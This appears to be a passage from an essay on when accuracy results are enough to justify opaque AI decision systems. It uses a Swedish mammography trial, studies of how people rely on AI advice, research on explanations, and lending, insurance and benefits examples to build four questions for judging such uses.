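| | Screening with AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the difference could be due to chance. The researchers had planned to show only that AI did not raise the rate by more than 20%, and the result narrowly met that standard.

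The rise in the share of cancers found is statistically significant. The published rates imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without, while interval cancers fell only from about 93 to 82. Because participants were assigned at random, the two groups should have started with similar numbers of cancers. Most of the roughly 76 extra cancers therefore probably would not have caused symptoms before the next screening. Finding them sooner may save lives, but some may have been slow-growing tumours that would never have done harm.

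The Swedish researchers compared two complete procedures, including how radiologists responded to the AI, whereas an accuracy score measures only the model's outputs. They also waited long enough to count many of the cancers that each procedure missed. Their results justify a hospital in using the procedure with AI on similar women even if no one can explain why the AI rated a particular scan as it did, but they don't justify letting the AI read scans alone.

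The lender could run a comparable trial by randomly assigning new applicants to model A or to its old method and comparing earnings and defaults. It would still not learn how many good borrowers each method turned away.

### Accurate aids and worse decisions

Most organisations have no such trial and rely on the model's accuracy, although a person often makes the final decision. Buijsman argues that an accurate model does not guarantee accurate decisions by the people who use it. Defenders of opaque systems also care about outcomes, so his argument challenges them by a standard they accept.

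In one experiment that Buijsman cites, Dell'Acqua (2022) had 181 professional recruiters evaluate 44 job candidates with help from an AI system. Recruiters whose aid was 85% accurate did worse overall than those whose aid was 75% accurate. They also spent less time on the task and clicked on less. Greater experience improved performance with the less accurate aid but reduced it with the more accurate one. Buijsman does not say how much worse the group with the more accurate aid did, so an employer cannot use the result to estimate its own losses. The result is still good evidence that a better model can make people less careful.

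People can also ignore good advice. Schemmer and colleagues (2023) asked participants to decide whether hotel reviews were deceptive, then showed them the output of a system that was 86% accurate and let them change their answers. Participants earned extra money for each correct answer. They were right 55.5% of the time without the AI and 53.9% with it, and when they disagreed with the AI, they kept their own answer 72% of the time.

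Stubbornness alone cannot explain that result. There were only two possible answers, so whenever a person and the AI disagreed, one of them was right. If people started at 55.5%, the AI was right about 86% of the reviews they saw, and they switched in a random 28% of disagreements, their accuracy should have risen by

0.28 × (86 − 55.5) ≈ 8.5 points

Either participants tended to switch when the AI was wrong, or the AI did much worse on the reviews in the experiment than its overall accuracy suggests. In the second case, we can learn little from the experiment about how people use an accurate aid.

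Publishing a model's accuracy only slightly helps people decide how far to rely on it. Yin and colleagues (2019) told some participants that a model was 95% accurate and others that it was 60% accurate. The first group agreed with it 81% of the time and the second 75%. Participants also adjusted too little to feedback on the model's actual performance. Those who saw it get 55% of cases right still agreed with it about 75% of the time, and those who saw it get every case right agreed only 85% to 90% of the time. In a financial game, Klingbeil and colleagues (2024) found that people followed advice from an AI even when it contradicted the available information and their own judgement.

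A larger study tested 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group. On a product innovation task, those who used GPT-4 performed 40% better than those who did not, though their ideas were 41% less diverse. On a business problem for which GPT-4 lacked important context, those who used it did 23% worse. A short training session widened this gap to 29%, compared with 16% for users without training. GPT-4 is far weaker than current models, so these percentages are out of date. A newer model would probably solve that business problem, but users would still need to recognise the problems it could not solve.

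Many of these studies used simulated tasks, often with members of the public working online. In the Swedish trial, trained radiologists used AI in their normal work, and screening found a larger share of cancers. The results are compatible because how well people use an aid depends on the job, the users and how the system presents its output. Together they make a strong case for testing the people and the system as a team, but a weaker one for requiring explanations. Buijsman accepts that there is no objection based on outcomes to an opaque system that still leads to better results in practice.

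### Whether explanations help people use a system

Common kinds of explanation mostly don't help people decide when to trust an output, though they should. Buijsman cites four studies, published between 2020 and 2023, in which explanations such as feature-importance scores or counterfactuals did little or nothing to improve people's reliance on the system or their overall performance.

Buijsman points out that explanations of this kind also did not help people predict what the system would do with new cases. So the participants probably did not understand the system any better, and the studies cannot show what real understanding would achieve. This is a reasonable reading, but an organisation has to choose among the explanations that exist. The reading also makes the case for explanation hard to refute, because a defender can dismiss any explanation that does not help as not a real one.

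Some explanations do seem to help. In studies by Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) and de Jong and colleagues (2025), people relied less on wrong answers and performed better overall when explanations were designed for the particular task to make the AI's answer easier to check. Spatola (2024) gave people reasoning puzzles and a chatbot that provided either answers alone or answers with explanations. People who saw only answers relied on the chatbot more, even after its accuracy fell. An explanation therefore seems most useful when checking it is easier than solving the problem from scratch. An explanation such as "the applicant's payslip shows £24,000" meets that condition, but a list of feature scores rarely does.

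Buijsman also argues that explanations help organisations correct a system over time. Tesla's driving software once mistook the full moon for an amber traffic light and slowed cars down on the motorway. The cause was easy to guess because the two look alike, but subtler faults are harder to diagnose from outputs. Knowing the cause may still not be enough, since developers often have few ways to change a network other than retraining it on different data. Buijsman concedes that the hope of precise repairs may be partly wishful thinking.

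### Reasons owed to the person

Even if a trial showed that the lender's own staff made better decisions with model A than with any alternative, some philosophers would still want the lender to explain its refusals. Their arguments, which Buijsman summarises, do not depend on explanations improving the results.

Vredenburgh (2022) bases a right to explanation on informed self-advocacy, a person's ability to look after her own interests when others make decisions about her. She needs to know the rules in advance so she can plan around them, and she needs to know afterwards what went wrong so she can hold someone accountable. A woman who doesn't know what lenders hold against her can do neither, so she loses some control over her life even if every decision is correct.

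Lazar (2024) argues that whoever runs an automated decision system has power over the people it assesses, and that in a democracy those who hold power must show that they have the authority to use it and are using it properly. Good results do not remove that duty, just as a government could not excuse secret laws by pointing out that they worked well. This argument applies most clearly to public agencies, but it also applies to private lenders if people cannot realistically avoid them.

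One reply is that disclosure about the system as a whole can meet both demands. The disclosures that Loi and colleagues recommend, for example, would let people object to the system and help them plan. Buijsman answers that such disclosures would not help someone challenge the reasoning in her own case, and a system that is acceptable overall can still make the wrong decision about one person.

Another reply is that a bad explanation serves neither purpose. The law student who follows a misleading approximation is worse off than one who knows she has no reliable advice. This is a good objection to careless explanations, but it does not remove the duty to explain. If the lender owes people true reasons and cannot get them from model A, it has a reason to use a different model or decide refusals differently.

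### Letting people make the decisions that need reasons

Buijsman favours the second option because only the final decision has to be explainable, and an opaque system can contribute to that decision without being part of the explanation.

In one hospital project, an AI system helps doctors assess patients for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, by suggesting possible diagnoses and the tests that would best distinguish between them. The doctor, not the system, makes the diagnosis, using test results that any colleague can check. A health insurer uses another AI system to pay claims with high scores automatically. Employees assess all the other claims without help from the AI, and the insurer tells them only that these cases are complicated. People whose claims are paid don't need an explanation, and anyone whose claim fails can get reasons from the employee who rejected it.

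The lender could copy the insurer. Model A would approve 7,600 of the 10,000 borrowers, and a loan officer who did not see the scores would assess the other 2,400, of whom 1,000 would repay and 1,400 would default. Because a default costs the lender four times what a repaid loan earns, the officer would have to approve more than four good borrowers for every bad one to do better than refusing all 2,400. If she approved 500 of the good borrowers and 100 of the bad ones, the lender would gain 500 − 4 × 100 = 100 units, before paying her salary. If she approved 150 bad borrowers instead of 100, the lender would lose 100 units.

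Another weakness of the design is that an officer who knows that the model rejected every file she reviews may refuse applicants for that reason while citing another. To check for this, the lender could mix in some files that the model would have approved. If she refused those nearly as often as the rest, the lender would know that she was not using the files' contents to tell the two groups apart.

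### Four questions for judging a use

These arguments suggest four questions for anyone deciding whether good test results are enough:

1. **Can anyone observe the true outcome, including for people the system turns down?** If not, the tests may miss the errors that do those people the most harm.
2. **Can someone reverse an error in time?** If so, an explanation is valuable because it helps people to find the error. If not, an explanation after the event comes too late, and preventing errors in the first place matters more.
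3. **Does the organisation owe the person reasons?** Babic and colleagues consider the claim to a justification strongest when a decision is sensitive, distributes something scarce or has severe consequences.
4. **Can a human justify the decision independently?** If so, the organisation may not need to explain the system at all.

| Question | Cancer scan | Loan refusal | Benefits refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
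| Observable outcome | Mostly, through further tests and later diagnoses | No, unless the lender grants some loans it would normally refuse | Only when someone reviews the case properly |
| Reversible error | A false alarm usually is, a missed cancer may not be | Often, if the applicant challenges it quickly | The money is, but not an eviction in the meantime |
| Reasons owed | An honest account of the result and what happens next | Yes, and US and EU law require them | Yes, because the state is using its power over someone who may depend on the money |
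| Independent justification | Yes for a diagnosis, from further tests | Only if an officer assesses the file herself | Yes, by applying the legal conditions to the facts |

For the cancer scan, test results can be enough if they come from a trial of the whole procedure. A woman whom the hospital calls back will have more tests, and any diagnosis will rest on those. A woman whose cancer the screening misses is a harder case, because she gets no further tests. An explanation of the AI's output would rarely help her, since she has no reason to ask for one. She is protected because the researchers counted missed cancers and at least one radiologist looked at every scan. A hospital that removed the radiologist would need a new trial.

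For the loan, test results can justify approvals but not refusals, because the lender will find out about its wrongful approvals but not its wrongful refusals, and it owes reasons to the people it refuses. The lender can use a readable model, check the explanations of an opaque one, or pay an officer to decide the difficult cases. The choice depends partly on cost.

Test results are least adequate for the benefits refusal. Suppose a system is right about 95% of the claimants it marks as ineligible. The other 5% meet the legal conditions for the benefit, and they remain entitled to it even if they resemble people who don't. An agency can use the system to choose which claims to examine first, if it also tests whether the system singles out particular groups. But an official can refuse a claim only by identifying the condition that the claimant fails and showing the evidence, and the accuracy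 figure is then unnecessary.
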